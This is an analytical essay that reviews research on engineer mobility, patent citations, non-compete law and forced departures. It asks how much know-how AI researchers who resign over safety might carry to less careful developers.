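A US patent lists its inventors, the company that owns it and relevant earlier patents. The law requires applicants to disclose the relevant earlier patents they know of, and a patent examiner compiles the final list. If an engineer files a patent for one chipmaker in 1985 and another for a different chipmaker in 1989, a researcher can infer that the engineer changed employers in between. The researcher can then check whether the second company's patents cite the first company's work unusually often.

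Two companies that make the same kind of chip would sometimes cite each other's patents even if they never exchanged staff. Researchers therefore pair each patent of interest with a control, a patent in the same technical class from about the same date, and look for citations beyond what the controls would predict. If 12% of the patents that a group of recruits cite belong to their old employers, and 2% of the controls do (both figures are invented), researchers attribute the extra ten percentage points to what the recruits brought with them.

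Citations are an imperfect record of learning. Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, note that applicants add some citations to avoid lawsuits or clarify their claims, and that examiners add many others. In large samples, however, citations track flows of knowledge quite well. The method also covers only engineers who patent both before and after they move. It misses recruits who become managers and pass on knowledge in conversation, as well as recruits whose knowledge is out of date and who never invent again, so it could underestimate or overestimate how much knowledge recruits bring.

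A larger difficulty in applying these studies to AI is that patents are public. The hiring firm could have read them without hiring anybody, whereas the worry about resignations concerns unpublished knowledge. Oettl and Agrawal (2008) observed that inventors often need unwritten knowledge as well as written knowledge to apply an idea, and that getting the unwritten part often takes direct contact with the original inventor. So when citations rise after a hire, some unwritten knowledge probably came too. But patents do not record secrets, failed attempts or the many small choices that nobody thinks worth patenting. A recruit who persuades new colleagues to abandon a hopeless approach could save them months without producing any citations.

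Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, used patent citations to find out why knowledge tends to stay near where it originated. They started from important semiconductor patents, compared the locations of the patents that cited them with those of matched controls, and followed the careers of the engineers who held the patents. Knowledge stayed local only in some regions, most clearly in Silicon Valley. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer*, describe these as regions where engineers often changed employers but seldom left the area. Almeida and Kogut also found that after a firm hired an engineer, it cited that person's earlier patents more than its technical profile would predict.

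The movement of people between nearby firms therefore explains much more than proximity alone. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in or near Silicon Valley, so it is at least plausible that a resignation there could speed up a rival. But frequent moves between firms also weaken the case against any single resignation. The regional economist AnnaLee Saxenian, whom Singh and Agrawal quote, put annual staff turnover at the valley's electronics firms in the 1970s at more than 35%, and at up to 59% in small firms. Where people change jobs that often, a rival has many other ways to learn what a particular engineer knows, so r, the share of the gain it would have made anyway, is high.

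### When a recruit brings something new

Some hires transfer much more knowledge than others. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, studied the patents of engineers who left American firms for foreign ones. They found that a hire was more likely to bring the old firm's knowledge along when the hiring firm's research was less tied to its own past work, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's core technologies. Rosenkopf and Almeida, in *Overcoming Local Search Through Alliances and Mobility*, studied citations between semiconductor firms and also found that hiring was more useful when the firms' technologies differed. Knowledge followed engineers whether the firms were near each other or far apart. Firms in the same field already learn about each other through joint papers, technical committees and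 friendships, so they may already know much of what a recruit from a close competitor can tell them.

A pretraining researcher who moves between frontier developers would meet at most one of the three conditions. The new employer already has people with the same expertise, and pretraining is at the core of its business. The condition about past work might hold if the new employer is young or has recently started over. Taken at face value, these findings suggest that k is smaller for moves between AI laboratories than for the moves in the study.

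These results call for some caution because citations are good evidence that a firm has turned to a new subject, but much weaker evidence that it has finished planned work sooner. Recruits from distant fields tend to bring about the first kind of change. A recruit from a direct competitor may mostly contribute speed, which is what matters in a race between developers working on nearly the same thing.

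The research on Korea and Taiwan comes closer to that situation because it concerns firms that were trying to catch up. Song and his co-authors began with 78 engineers whose names seemed to appear first on American semiconductor patents and later on Korean or Taiwanese ones, and kept the 28 whose moves they could confirm. These engineers filed 72 patents before moving and 82 afterward. The later patents contained 572 citations and cited the engineers' old employers significantly more often than the controls did. They did not cite other patents from the engineers' old region significantly more often, which suggests that the engineers carried knowledge of a particular company rather than of the area around it. Since the later patents were the engineers' own, the citations are evidence that the engineers kept using what they had learned, but not that their new colleagues learned it too.

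Song et al. drew their evidence about the colleagues from interviews and company histories. When Samsung entered the memory-chip business in 1983, NEC, Toshiba, Texas Instruments and Intel all refused to license their technology to it. Micron, then a start-up in financial trouble, agreed to license its designs but was reluctant to reveal know-how that Samsung could use in later chips. Samsung opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley and staffed it with engineers from IBM, Intel, National Semiconductor and other American firms. The laboratory had mastered the design and production of 64K chips six months after Samsung announced its entry. Competitors had predicted that this would take more than three years. Ten months later the laboratory had its own next-generation design, which was rated above Micron's. By 1994 Samsung had become the first company to develop a 256M chip.

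Recruits clearly mattered to this success. Of Samsung's 36 development team leaders in 1989, 14 had worked abroad, and 12 of those had both studied and worked in the United States. Korean firms paid some recruits three or four times as much as their own chief executives. But the Silicon Valley laboratory employed up to 260 local engineers in its peak year, and Samsung also licensed designs, received help from equipment makers and spent 12.6% of its 1987 sales on research. Nobody can separate the recruits' contribution from these other factors. The case is good evidence that a well-funded follower can use hiring to get around a leader's refusal to share, but it provides little evidence of how much one additional engineer contributed. A less careful AI developer with plenty of money and chips would be in a somewhat similar position, and it too would need to recruit many people.

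### How much a firm uses a recruit's earlier work

Singh and Agrawal measured the effect of an individual hire. Among patents applied for between 1981 and 1990, across all technologies, they found 3,976 by inventors who later moved to another firm. For each, they chose a control patent by an inventor who did not move. They then counted how often the hiring firm cited each patent, year by year, for 12 years after the application. The averages below are citations per patent per year.

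| | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits' patents | 0.0140 | 0.0396 |
| Control patents | 0.0051 | 0.0061 |

Earlier studies had mostly compared the two groups after the move. By that measure, with other characteristics of the patents and firms held constant, recruits' patents received 484% more citations than the controls did. But the hiring firms were already citing their future recruits nearly three times as often as the controls before anyone moved, presumably because they recruited these people partly for the work they were citing. Singh and Agrawal therefore subtracted the gap before the move (0.0089) from the gap after it (0.0335), which leaves 0.0246 extra citations a year. Their preferred estimate, which also uses a separate baseline for each patent, is 0.0283. This is 202% of the rate before the move, added on top of that rate, so a firm roughly triples its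 use of an inventor's earlier ideas after hiring that person.

The 202% figure is large because the baseline is tiny. At 0.0283 extra citations a year, each earlier patent gains one citation from the new employer about every 35 years, and a recruit with 20 earlier patents would bring slightly more than one every two years. The knowledge may still have been important, since one citation may represent a great deal of practical use, but the 202% does not measure how much faster the hiring firm advanced.

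The result held when they matched the patents more strictly. For 2,543 of the recruits' patents, they found control patents that were also similar in how often others had cited them before the move, how long the inventor had been patenting and a few other respects. The estimate barely changed, at 0.0296, and there was no sign of a rise in the two years before the hire. They then asked who inside the firm was responsible for the extra citations.

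| Who made the extra citations | Citations per patent per year | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| The recruit | 0.0135 | 46% |
| People who had patented with the recruit | 0.0066 | 22% |
| Everyone else at the firm | 0.0095 | 32% |

Nearly half of what looks like a firm learning from its recruit is therefore the recruit continuing to work on the same ideas. For at least eight years after the move, recruits still accounted for more than a third of their new employers' citations to the recruits' earlier patents. Singh and Agrawal had expected that share to shrink quickly as colleagues absorbed the knowledge, but it hardly shrank.

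The effect of a resignation therefore depends almost as much on the new job as on the new employer. If a rival hires a pretraining researcher to work on pretraining, it gets all three parts of the rise. Someone who moves to a less careful developer to monitor its models, like one of the ten insiders Shlegeris imagined, would give it little of the first part and probably less of the second. A developer may also lose what a recruit brings if the recruit leaves. Coxon spent only four months at Anthropic after moving from OpenAI, and if AI researchers resemble these inventors, Anthropic lost much of its ability to use his earlier work when he left.

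These estimates describe people whom firms chose to hire, and firms do not choose at random. *Markets for Inventors*, an analysis of who left IBM, found that the quality of inventors' work affected their chance of moving. A firm might also hire an expert as part of a decision to enter a field, and would have used the expert's ideas even without the hire. Singh and Agrawal acknowledge that their method cannot rule this out, and they prefer to say that hiring "facilitates" the use of ideas rather than causes it. Changes in non-compete law offer a cleaner test because they affect who can move for reasons unrelated to any one person's ideas.

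Knowledge can also flow back to the company the engineer left. Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, found that semiconductor firms that lost employees became more likely to cite the patents of the firms that hired them. Presumably, former colleagues stay in touch and the old employer pays attention to what they do next. If this happens in AI, a careful developer would recover part of its loss by learning about its rival. It would probably recover less from someone who left in protest and stopped speaking to former colleagues, though many who resign over safety remain on good terms with their old teams.

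### AI workers in employment records

Patents are of limited use for studying AI because companies keep many valuable methods secret and publish others as papers. Job histories avoid this problem, but they don't show which ideas a person took to a new employer. In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) traced AI workers between about 16,000 US firms, using more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 assembled by the workforce data company Revelio Labs. They counted someone as an AI worker if their job title or description contained a term such as "machine learning" or "neural network". About 1.2 million people qualified, or 0.2% of everyone in the data.

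Their main variable, the "AI pool", measures how much AI work went on at the firms from which a company hired its AI workers. For each of those firms, they calculated the share of the staff who were AI workers. They then averaged these shares, giving more weight to firms that had supplied more of the recruits over the previous five years:

AI pool = sum over source firms of (AI workers ÷ all workers at the source) × (share of the company's AI recruits who came from that source)

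Suppose a retailer hires eight AI workers from a bank where 1% of the staff work on AI, and two from a software company where 20% do. Its AI pool is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.20, or 0.048. If it hired eighty from the bank and twenty from the software company, its AI pool would be the same, because the variable depends only on the share of recruits who come from each employer.

Wang and colleagues then estimated how the sales of 3,502 listed companies depended on their capital, materials, ordinary workers, AI workers and AI pool. The coefficient on the AI pool was 0.005. Both sales and the pool are in logarithms, so a company with twice the AI pool of another sells about 0.35% more with the same inputs. Wang and colleagues describe the coefficient as a contribution to productivity of around 0.5%.

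Wang and his co-authors argue that the AI contribution is large for the number of people involved. Earlier studies of ordinary information technology (IT) put the equivalent contribution higher, at 2% to 3%, but IT workers were about 2% of the workforce and AI workers only 0.2%. Dividing each contribution by the workforce share gives 2.5 for AI and 1 to 1.5 for IT. Wang and his co-authors conclude that AI spillovers are two to three times as large as IT spillovers, although the division gives a ratio of about 1.7 to 2.5.

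That multiple depends heavily on which estimates are used. Companies that hire AI workers from technically advanced firms tend to hire other IT staff from them too, and when Wang and his co-authors accounted for this, the AI coefficient fell from 0.005 to 0.002. Scaled in the same way, AI spillovers would then be no larger than those in the older IT studies. But the same calculation put the coefficient for ordinary IT hires at only 0.005, and compared with that figure, AI spillovers are four times as large. The evidence for some gain is stronger than the evidence for any particular multiple.

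The gain also depended on the kind of firm the recruits had left. Wang and his co-authors calculated a second pool that measured how flat the source firms' hierarchies were. When they included both pools, the flat pool had a coefficient of 0.007 and the original AI pool had no detectable effect, so hiring from AI-intensive firms with steep hierarchies brought little gain. Experimental habits at the source firm, such as prototyping and testing product variants on users, had a similar but weaker association with sales, which disappeared when the calculation included flatness. The researchers' explanation is that people in flat, experimental firms do more varied work and learn how the parts of a project fit together. Consistent with this, recruits from such firms more often had job titles that combined several roles and received larger raises when they moved.

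This would be useful to know about frontier developers, some of which pride themselves on having few layers of management. But the measure of flatness is the number of employees divided by the number of levels in their job titles. A company with 50,000 employees and ten levels scores 5,000, while a start-up with 50 employees and five levels scores 10. The "hierarchical" firms therefore include many small ones, and the result may partly mean that recruits from large employers were more valuable. A research company of a few hundred people could feel flat to its staff and still get a low score.

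Another common problem is that successful companies can attract people from the best places. Wang and his co-authors compared companies within an industry rather than each company with its own past, so lasting differences between companies could have affected the result. They tried to address this by using two sources of variation outside the company's control, one of which was how strictly the states its recruits came from enforced non-compete agreements. The coefficient on the AI pool remained positive.

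*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps AI workers' moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. Among companies that hired any AI workers from other firms in a given year, the top tenth made 55.8% of those hires in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. Hiring of other workers was more concentrated, at about 83%, but that figure hardly changed. Companies that had already hired many AI workers also tended to attract more than their proportional share of later AI hires, which was not true for other workers.

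Despite this concentration, membership of the leading group changed from year to year. In the United States, an average of 72.6% of the companies in the most central tenth of the AI network were still in that group a year later, compared with 90.5% in the network for other workers. The concentration makes it likely that someone who leaves one large AI employer and stays in the field will end up at another. The turnover means that a company outside the leading group can join it fairly quickly, as a lagging developer with enough money would hope to do.

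Li and colleagues also asked whether a company's place in this network was related to its value. They used PageRank, a method devised for ranking web pages, which gives a company a high score if it hires from companies that themselves have high scores. A rise of one standard deviation in this score was associated with about 2.3% higher company value the following year, after accounting for the size of the AI workforce, other employees, assets and cash. Companies whose position in the network had improved sharply were worth about 10% more in the following years than similar companies without such a jump.

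Investors evidently value something associated with hiring from well-connected companies, but it may not be the recruits' knowledge. Li and his co-authors point out that improving business prospects could attract both workers and investors. The companies with sharp improvements also expanded their AI staff and revenue, but the evidence that their earnings rose was inconclusive. If recruits were bringing valuable methods from their old employers, one might expect costs to fall relative to sales, but there was no clear sign that they did.

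### What people leave behind

Studies of hiring firms tend to emphasize what recruits bring. Wall Street analysts are useful for studying what recruits have to leave behind, because the magazine *Institutional Investor* ranks the best analysts every year, so outsiders can track their performance after a move. In *Can They Take It with Them?*, Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) found that star analysts who changed employers performed worse immediately after the move and for at least five years. The decline was greatest for those who joined less capable firms and those who moved alone. Analysts who moved between equally capable firms did worse for two years. Those who joined a more capable firm or brought teammates with them showed no significant decline.

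A good part of the analysts' performance turned out to depend on their colleagues and firm, even though their work consists largely of one person's judgment about a set of companies and so seems more portable than an AI researcher's. A pretraining researcher's work depends even more on the old employer's code, data, computers and staff. The most worrying move under the know-how argument is one person going alone from a leading developer to a weaker one, which combines the two circumstances in which the analysts fared worst.

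The comparison has limits. Groysberg and his co-authors measured how well the analysts did their own jobs, but a recruit whose own work is disappointing can still tell new colleagues something valuable. An analyst's clients and sales force have no close equivalent in AI research. A less careful developer might also lag in methods but have more computing power per researcher than the company the recruit left. Still, nearly half of the rise that Singh and Agrawal measured came from recruits using their own earlier ideas, so anything that makes recruits less productive also reduces a large part of what their employers gain.

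The finding about teams supports the exception noted with the speed-up formula, that people who leave together may add more than they would separately. Founding a company is the most complete way of leaving together. *Who Leaves, Where to, and Why Worry?* (Campbell, Ganco and colleagues, 2012) used US census records of law firms and their employees to compare moves to established rivals with moves to new firms, or spin-outs. Highly paid employees were less likely to leave, but those who did were more likely to go to a spin-out. Losing people to spin-outs harmed the old firm's performance more than losing them to established competitors, even after the researchers accounted for observable differences in the quality of those who left.

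Founders of a law firm can rebuild much of what they had before, with the same colleagues, clients and ways of working, while a lawyer who joins an established rival has to fit into what is already there. The founders of Anthropic similarly left OpenAI and built their own organization. If the pattern holds in AI, a resignation that leads to a new company hurts the old developer more than one that leads to an established competitor. However, the study measured only the old firm's loss, which could be larger or smaller than the new firm's gain. Law firms also need little capital, whereas anyone founding a frontier developer has to raise billions of dollars before the know-how is of much use.

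### From these industries to frontier developers

Most of the AI workers in the employment records do work quite different from training frontier models. The terms Wang and his co-authors searched for include "recommender systems", "random forests" and the names of common software libraries, and the listed companies in their data had an average of only 16 AI workers each. These people mostly apply existing methods to a bank's loans or a retailer's inventory. They largely learn how to make AI work inside a business and take that knowledge to their next employer, which helps explain why varied experience was so valuable. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were private throughout the years the two studies covered, so neither study could measure what those developers gained from their recruits. Google and Meta do appear, but the people who train their largest models are a small part of their AI staff.

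The studies also measure time too coarsely for a race in which the strongest open-weight model is 93 days behind the leaders. Singh and Agrawal could often date a move only to within a couple of years, and they followed its effects in two-year periods, so an idea that a hiring firm took up within a week would look the same as one it took up after 18 months. They also found hiring firms still citing recruits' earlier patents eight years after the move. Much of what a pretraining researcher knows about the current generation of models probably loses its value within a year or two, as rivals find the same things or move on to different methods. Knowledge that passes slowly from a recruit to colleagues would have little time to spread before then, which is a reason to expect a lower k than the patent studies might suggest. However, AI laboratories may put a recruit's knowledge to use sooner,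 because they can test an idea within days, while a chipmaker may need months to change a production process.

Nearly everyone in these studies moved for ordinary reasons, such as better pay, more interesting work or a return home. None of the studies recorded motives or separated out people who left because they objected to what their employer was doing. The measured gains come from moves that both sides wanted, usually because the new employer valued what the recruit already knew. Someone who resigned over safety and then joined a less careful developer might well refuse to continue their old work, or might have accepted the job only on condition of doing something else.

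Singh and Agrawal's breakdown gives a rough idea of how much that refusal could matter. If neither the recruit nor the recruit's close collaborators build on the earlier ideas, 32% of the usual rise remains. Applying the same proportion to k would lower the high estimate of the speed-up from 2.7 days to about 0.9 days. This is only an illustration, because some of the remaining 32% may also depend on the recruit's willingness to answer questions.

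On the other hand, someone who believes a former employer is endangering the public may feel less bound by its confidentiality rules than someone who left for a higher salary, and may talk more freely about what happened there. Some of what they say, such as how the old employer's monitoring failed, could make a less careful developer safer.

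## Natural experiments from changes in law and forced departures

Suppose an AI developer raises several billion dollars, hires fifty researchers from rivals and spends most of the remaining money on chips. If its models are much better a year later, the recruits' know-how may explain part of the improvement, but the chips would have helped anyway, and investors may have provided the money because the company was already doing well. Studies of ordinary job changes all face a version of this problem, because growing firms both hire more and improve more. Researchers can adjust for a firm's size and past results, but not for prospects that only the firm and its recruits can see.

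A natural experiment gets around this by using moves that an event outside the firms caused or prevented, such as a change in the law, a political purge or a sudden death. If the event had nothing to do with how well the firms were doing, researchers can be more confident that the moves explain what happened next. Such events are rare, and the best-studied ones happened long before frontier AI developers existed.

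### Michigan's accidental repeal

Economists have long suspected that engineers in Silicon Valley change jobs so often because California does not enforce non-compete agreements. Comparing California with other states could not show whether they were right. Marx and Fleming point out in *Non-compete Agreements* that engineers might move to California to escape a non-compete at home, but they might also move for the jobs or the weather.

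Michigan provided a better test. In March 1985 its legislature passed an antitrust reform that repealed a number of old statutes, including one that had banned non-competes since 1905. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, read more than twenty pages of legislative analysis and found no mention of non-competes as a reason for the bill. "We backed our way into it," Louis Rabaut, a lawyer who practiced in the state at the time, told them. The accident matters because if employers had lobbied for the repeal when they were losing staff, high mobility would have caused the change in the law. Lawyers soon noticed the change and publicized it. In 1987 the legislature required non-competes to be reasonable in length and scope, but it did not restore the ban.

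The researchers used patents to follow 98,468 inventors who, before the repeal, had been active in Michigan or in one of ten states that did not enforce non-competes before or after it: Alaska, California, Connecticut, Minnesota, Montana, Nevada, North Dakota, Oklahoma, Washington and West Virginia. They compared the change in job mobility in Michigan with the change in the other ten states, a method called difference-in-differences. This keeps a nationwide rise or fall in job changes from being mistaken for an effect of the repeal.

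In the version published in 2009, Marx and Fleming reported that the mobility of Michigan's inventors fell by 8.1% relative to that of inventors in the comparison states. The 2008 manuscript put the fall at 19.8% for inventors outside the car industry, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. In the manuscript's raw data, mobility in Michigan leveled off after the repeal while it kept rising elsewhere. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that Michigan would otherwise have kept pace with places like California.

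The effect was stronger for people whose skills were narrow or closely tied to their employer. In the manuscript, mobility fell by a further 12.4% for each standard deviation of technical specialization. A software developer bound by a non-compete can work at a bank, but a specialist's best offers come from direct competitors, which the non-compete rules out. Pretraining researchers are among the most specialized employees.

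The average fall in mobility of 8.1% also includes many people who had never signed a non-compete. In a survey of engineers that Marx and Fleming describe, nearly half said an employer had asked them to sign one. If half of Michigan's inventors had signed, and the repeal affected nobody else, mobility among those who signed fell by about 16%. Rabaut also thought that enforcement had weakened over time because "judges got sick of noncompetes." On a scale from 1 to 10, he rated enforcement at 1 before the repeal, 8 just after it and between 4 and 6 later.

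A randomized experiment found larger effects among people who had definitely received the offers. In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr worked with two finance firms that made about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters, with randomly varied pay and non-compete terms. Removing a non-compete raised movement between the competing employers by 30% to 57%. It caused no detectable leak of information, and the data were precise enough to rule out even small effects. The leakage result is weak evidence about AI, because a freelance recruiter on a short contract knows nothing comparable to how a frontier model was trained. Still, moving to a competitor is different from passing a rival's secrets to it, and the Michigan study measured only the moves.

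Other research on non-competes comes closer to measuring knowledge. Marx and Fleming cite evidence that knowledge spreads less in states that enforce non-competes, as one would expect if people carry it with them. They also cite a study that found listed companies spent less on research and development in those states. One might have expected higher spending, since the companies had less reason to fear that employees would take the results elsewhere.

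### Where blocked inventors went

A non-compete may keep someone from joining a local rival but not a distant one. *Regional disadvantage?* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) used the Michigan repeal again, this time to test whether inventors left the state. It counted a move when an inventor's next patent belonged to a new employer in a state that did not enforce non-competes. The study matched Michigan's inventors with similar ones in the comparison states and covered 1975 to 1996. The table gives the percentage of patents that showed such a move.

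| Inventors | Before the repeal | After the repeal |
|---|---|---|
| All, Michigan | 0.24% | 0.32% |
| All, comparison states | 0.20% | 0.13% |
| With many collaborators, Michigan | 0.21% | 0.51% |
| With many collaborators, comparison states | 0.29% | 0.20% |

Emigration rose by about a third in Michigan and fell by about a third elsewhere, so Michigan's rate doubled relative to the rate elsewhere. The absolute effect was small, about 1.5 additional moves per 1,000 patents. It was much larger among inventors with many collaborators, who presumably had the most to tell a new employer.

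The decline of Michigan's car industry does not seem to explain the result. A general exodus would have raised moves from Michigan to states that enforced non-competes, but those moves fell over the same period. The result also held when the researchers excluded California, whose technology boom might have drawn people from anywhere. The effect disappeared when they analyzed the data as if Ohio had changed its law instead. They also found no effect on transfers within a single company, which non-competes do not restrict.

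Other people stayed in Michigan but left their field. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) found that technical professionals became more likely to switch industries after the repeal, and that those who switched earned less. Marx interviewed 52 patent holders in speech recognition, a field close to today's AI, and found that a quarter of those who had signed a non-compete and then changed jobs also changed industries. None of those who changed industries had been sued, but they acted on what they thought their old employer might do.

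An enforceable non-compete therefore makes someone who resigns less likely to join a nearby competitor soon afterward. Some people will leave the field, and some will move to places where nobody can enforce the agreement. In AI, the obvious place is California, where many of the competitors are.

### What the law stops AI staff from doing

California has refused to enforce non-competes since the 1870s. With limited exceptions, its Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains someone from "a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind." The state's courts have also applied this rule to newcomers. In 1998, one refused to enforce a non-compete that an employee had signed with a company in Maryland. A statute in force since 2024 makes such agreements unenforceable wherever the employee signed them.

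Even an unenforceable agreement may deter people who do not know the law. Marx and colleagues cite a finding that 58% of the California companies in a database of large listed firms used non-competes anyway. Frontier AI researchers are probably harder to deter this way, because they can afford lawyers and their prospective employers have many. A careful developer in San Francisco cannot lawfully bar its researchers from joining a less careful one. Whether someone who resigns there meets the destination and care conditions depends on that person's choice and on who is hiring.

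British courts, by contrast, will enforce a non-compete that goes no further than the employer reasonably needs, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that the company had put some of its British staff under six-month non-competes, and some senior researchers under year-long ones, while continuing to pay them. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that staff kept asking him how to escape their notice periods and non-competes. Unlike someone under a non-compete, a person serving a notice period is still an employee, and the company can keep them away from current work.

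Six months is about twice the 93-day lag of the strongest open-weight model. If a developer with that lag hired someone after a six-month wait, it would probably already have passed the level of the models the old employer had released when the person stopped work. The recruit's knowledge of unreleased models and failed approaches might still be valuable. But the wait lowers k in the speed-up formula, the share of the lag the recruit can close, and raises r, the share of the gain the developer would have made anyway.

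These agreements also apply regardless of the new employer's safety record. A DeepMind researcher who wants to join Anthropic because it has a better safety rating may have to wait as long as one who wants to join xAI. A broadly worded agreement could even cover a non-profit that trains models for safety research. Highly paid people can afford to wait. When Vic Gundotra left Microsoft for Google in 2006, he did not contest his non-compete, and Google announced that he would spend a year on philanthropy before starting.

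Trade-secret law also applies in California, but it restricts what people take or disclose rather than where they work. On June 15, 2026, US District Judge Rita Lin dismissed a suit in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that Lin ruled xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer, to misappropriate its trade secrets. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI had already revised its complaint once and still had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information. Lin did not allow another revision, so xAI could only appeal.

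The ruling shows that an employer has to prove more than that a rival hired its engineers. The alleged leak also ran in the opposite direction from the one feared in safety-motivated resignations. The *AI Safety Index* gave xAI an F and OpenAI a C, so any secrets would have gone from the less careful developer to the more careful one.

OpenAI is also defending a suit that Apple filed in July 2026. Apple accuses OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary io Products and two former Apple employees of taking confidential information to speed up OpenAI's move into consumer devices, according to Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*. In October, OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to collect forensic images of 14 employees' devices (Levytam, 2026, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*). OpenAI has also accused a former worker of taking confidential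 files about an unreleased AI product to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. By October 28, the case was moving toward trial, and the judge had ordered OpenAI to disclose more about its employees' devices and its recruitment practices, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026).

Trade secret law protects secrets that an employee carries only in memory, but the old employer has to find out that someone used them and then prove it. This is difficult because a forensic image of a laptop can show which files an employee copied, but not which failed experiments they remember. Non-disclosure agreements have the same weakness. Some American courts have accepted that a recruit would "inevitably disclose" secrets in a new job, which allows an employer to ask a judge to block the job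 itself. California's courts have rejected this doctrine.

| Restraint | What it can stop | What it leaves open | Enforceable in California? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret law | Taking or using files, code and identifiable secrets | The new job, general skill and, in practice, much of what the person remembers | Yes |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Passing on confidential information | The new job and general skill | Yes, but breaches are hard to detect |
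| Notice period | Starting the new job until the notice ends | Any job afterward | Rarely long enough to matter |
| Non-compete | Working for a competitor for a set time | Work outside the field, and any job once the term ends | No |

Someone who resigns over safety and copies nothing faces little risk from a trade-secret suit over their general skill. That skill may be the most useful thing they bring to a less careful developer in California.

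### Chemists who fled Germany

The Michigan studies concern people who wanted to change jobs and found it harder. Forced departures are the closest historical parallel to leaving for reasons other than pay. In April 1933, the Nazi government passed a law that removed Jews and people it considered politically unreliable from the civil service, which included the universities. By 1944, about 133,000 German Jewish émigrés had found refuge in the United States, about 2,400 of them academics, according to a review of *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014).

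Moser and her co-authors studied how the refugee chemists affected American invention by comparing US patenting in the émigrés' fields with US patenting in the fields of other German chemists. They chose this comparison because Germans had dominated chemistry early in the century, and American inventors might have been catching up in all the areas where Germans worked. They counted patents by American inventors so that the émigrés' own inventions would not account for the result. After the émigrés arrived, patenting by Americans rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields relative to the other fields.

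Even forced departures leave some room for selection, because American universities might have been more willing to take in chemists whose fields were already growing in the United States. Moser and colleagues therefore used the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, which could not have depended on who later found a post in America. They still found that US invention had increased substantially.

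The 31% increase is good evidence that people carry valuable knowledge across borders and that others build on it, but it is much weaker evidence for a large k. The increase came from new researchers who entered the émigrés' fields, while the American inventors already in those fields did not become more productive. At a frontier developer, the pretraining team corresponds to those inventors. If AI followed the same pattern, a recruit would do little to speed up that team's existing work and would matter more by drawing people into a method the company had neglected, since pretraining already has enough people who want to work on it.

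Moser and her co-authors chose chemistry partly because patents record chemical inventions well. Émigré physicists, including those who worked on the Manhattan Project, often produced classified work that nobody patented. Unpublished knowledge about training models is more like that classified physics than patented chemistry, so the émigrés' most relevant contribution may be the hardest to measure. The study also concerns long-term effects on whole fields, so its 31% figure cannot sensibly be converted into days in a race between companies.

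The main difference between the émigré chemists and AI researchers who resign over safety is how much choice they have. The Nazi government expelled the chemists, and they took what posts they could get. An AI researcher who resigns over safety can turn down a less careful developer, join a more careful one or leave the field, and probably has an opinion about which is right. Because the chemists had so little choice, the émigré study is convincing about cause and can suggest what happens once skilled people arrive somewhere. For the same reason, it provides no evidence about p, the probability that someone who leaves on principle goes to a developer they consider dangerous, and the counter-claim depends on that decision.

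### The colleagues who stayed

The dismissals also provide evidence about how departures affect the departments left behind. Between 13% and 18% of researchers at German universities lost their posts in 1933 and 1934, according to a Japanese summary of the research, *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果* (Onozuka, 2012). Those dismissed had better records than average, and several had won Nobel Prizes. Some departments lost more than half of their researchers, while others in the same university lost nobody. A department's losses depended on its members' ancestry and politics rather than on its scientific prospects, so the differences in losses between departments were close to random.

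Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, used this difference to study the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts. He followed everyone in these subjects at German universities from 1925 to 1938. In the 2012 published version, he found no evidence that losing colleagues from the same department, even outstanding scientists, reduced the output of those who stayed.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008; final version 2010) seems to have found the opposite. It tracked the publications of the coauthors of 112 academic stars who died early and unexpectedly. After a star's death, the coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover.

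The studies disagree mostly because they measured the effect of a loss on different people. Waldinger's published result is about scientists in the same department, many of whom had never worked together, while Azoulay and his colleagues studied co-authors, wherever they were. Waldinger also studied co-authors in a February 2009 version of *Peer Effects in Science*, and found that losing one of average quality reduced a scientist's productivity by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. So collaborators lost output in both settings. The American study also found that a star's influence depended more on shared ideas than on shared location or social ties, which fits with the lack of any effect on German departments.

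Losing an average co-author in Germany did more damage than losing a star in the United States, surprisingly, given that the dismissed scientists were still alive. This may be because most of them emigrated soon after their dismissal and almost stopped working with those who stayed. Scientists in the 1930s also wrote papers with fewer people, so each co-author probably mattered more. Neither explanation is certain, and the German figures come from a working paper.

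None of these estimates includes the work that the missing scientists would have done. A department can lose a lot of output even if every remaining member is as productive as before. Waldinger later compared the dismissals with the wartime bombing of university buildings, as the forum essay *Bombs, Brains, and Science* describes. Losing a given share of its scientists reduced a department's output more than losing the same share of its facilities, and the harm lasted longer.

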